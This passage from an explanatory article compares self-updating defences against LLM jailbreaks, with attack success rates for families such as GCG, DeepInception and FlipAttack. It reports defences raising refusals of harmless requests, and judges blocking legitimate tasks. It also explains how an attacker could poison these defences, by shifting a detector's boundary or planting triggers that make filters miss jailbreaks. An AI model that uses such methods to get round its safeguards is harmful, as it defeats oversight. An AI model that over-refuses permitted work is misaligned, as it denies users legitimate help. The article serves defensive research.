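|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

Most of the misses on these attacks came from step 2, because the language model had trouble separating the request from partly nonsensical text. The false alarms occurred mainly because the moderation program reacted to words like "wound" and "abuse" in innocent prompts, and because the test model, Mistral-7B, sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Using a small test model saves money, but a jailbreak that works only on the service's own chatbot would fail on the test model and go undetected.

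Piet and colleagues don't recommend retraining automatically on these results, because a false positive rate of 1% is too high. They suggest passing suspicious prompts to human analysts, who could add new kinds of jailbreak to the detector's training data. This would supply correct labels where self-labelling fails.

### Writing rules instead of changing parameters

Many companies build on chatbots whose parameters they cannot change. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) describes a defence that stores what it learns as written rules. A language model first labels each prompt by its form, such as nested role-play, and ignores its subject. The system then looks up at most two rules for that form and instructs the chatbot to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright.

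Afterwards, a language model rates the response for harm on a scale of 1 to 10. A rating of 7 or more counts as a successful attack, and the system writes a new rule describing the form of the prompt and what to do about it. The list of rules starts empty. Because a rule describes a form, the rule written after one successful attack can protect against the same trick used for any other harmful purpose.

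Hu and Hooi tested four families of attack on 520 harmful requests. The table shows attack success without and with the rules, as judged by a separate model.

| Attack family | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0% → 1.4% | 58.0% → 1.9% | 5.1% → 0.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% → 1.1% | 20.7% → 0.8% | 28.5% → 0.1% |
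| FlipAttack | 30.4% → 0.4% | 45.0% → 0.2% | 10.3% → 0.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came after the first 20 prompts, once the system had written a rule for the attack in use. Each stream contained a single family of attack, as with Test-Time Immunization. The 0.1% figures are hard to explain, because one success in 520 is 0.2%, and the system normally needs at least one success before it can write a rule.

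The rules had little effect on general ability. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 68.7% to 66.8% on a general knowledge test and from 71.8% to 70.1% on school mathematics. The system made 3.07 times as many calls to language models as an undefended chatbot and took 1.43 times as long.

Adding rules made the chatbot more likely to refuse harmless requests. Hu and Hooi tested Qwen2.5-7B on safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It refused 3.6% of them with no rules and 9.6% with the rules from all four attack families. This contradicts the claim in their summary that refusals don't increase as the rules accumulate. They attribute the extra refusals to the model that labels prompts, not to the number of rules. But a wrong label does no harm unless there is a rule for it to trigger. They also report that the defence withstood an attack designed to avoid triggering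 its rules, but give no figures.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) did publish such figures in September, in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Their system also learns written policies from harmful responses, and it arranges them in a tree with general policies above specific ones. The attackers could query the defended system and revise their prompts based on its replies. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system cut the success rate of one such attack from 50% to 7.8% and of another from 98% to 17.8%. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't learn from attacks, reduced these rates only to 39.9% and 97.9%. This is better evidence than most in this field, although the attackers tried only to get past the policies, not to corrupt them.

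Le and colleagues also tested the defence with its policies frozen after the first 100 harmful requests. On a stream of adaptive attacks against another model, GLM-5.2, cumulative attack success was 23.4% without the defence, 13.4% with frozen policies, and 9.4% with policies that kept changing. The frozen policies therefore provided about 70% of the reduction in attack success. They also did less harm to legitimate work. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% without the defence, 64.7% with frozen policies, and 63.1% with policies that kept changing. The judge had marked some legitimate tasks as harmful because one of their steps looked suspicious, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar tasks.

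### Who can teach the defence the wrong lesson

These systems differ in how quickly they respond and in how easily an operator can undo a mistake.

| Defence | What starts the learning | What changes | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Immunization | An answer that the detector flags | The chatbot's later layers and the detector | Probably under a minute |
| Self-trained detector | Every prompt | A separate detector | Up to a week |
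| Hu and Hooi's rules | An answer that a language model rates as harmful | A list of written rules | By the next prompt |
| Sangfor's detector | A threat that staff have confirmed | A separate detector | 16 to 24 hours |

The fastest systems have no person in the loop. With Test-Time Immunization, anyone who can cause false alarms can train the chatbot to refuse normal requests, which seems to have happened without an attacker in the version with final-layer detection. With the self-trained detector, any jailbreak that gets through enters the training data labelled "benign". An attacker who knew this might start with prompts just inside the detector's boundary for benign prompts and gradually shift that boundary, exploiting the same property that makes self-labelling work.

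*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that similar systems are vulnerable. According to the paper, developers use the Rapid Response approach in production, including in Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In its experiments, an attacker who corrupts 1% of the training samples can make the retrained filter block up to 100% of harmless prompts that have a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contain a chosen trigger. The attacker does not need to control the labels or the benign samples. The assumption of unaware attackers is therefore hard to accept for any service whose methods are public.

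Written rules are the easiest to repair, because an operator can read them and delete a bad one. A bad update to a chatbot's parameters is harder to find, and undoing it may mean discarding later updates too. The self-trained detector falls in between, because its training data accumulate from week to week and an operator who found the bad samples could remove them and retrain.

In Sangfor's system, used since April 2026, staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it. A group of language models then writes and checks training data and retrains the detector. Each round takes about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process it replaced took 40 to 90. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled poorly. Each round trains a new detector on all the accumulated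 data, so the company can go back to the previous version if the new one is bad.

Ming and colleagues say they keep the human check on purpose because it makes the process hard to poison. The check also makes the defense slower to start. Test-Time Immunization appears to have learned from two detected attacks, while Sangfor's staff wait for 30 examples and then need most of a day. That delay is probably worth accepting for a service where each harmful answer does limited damage.
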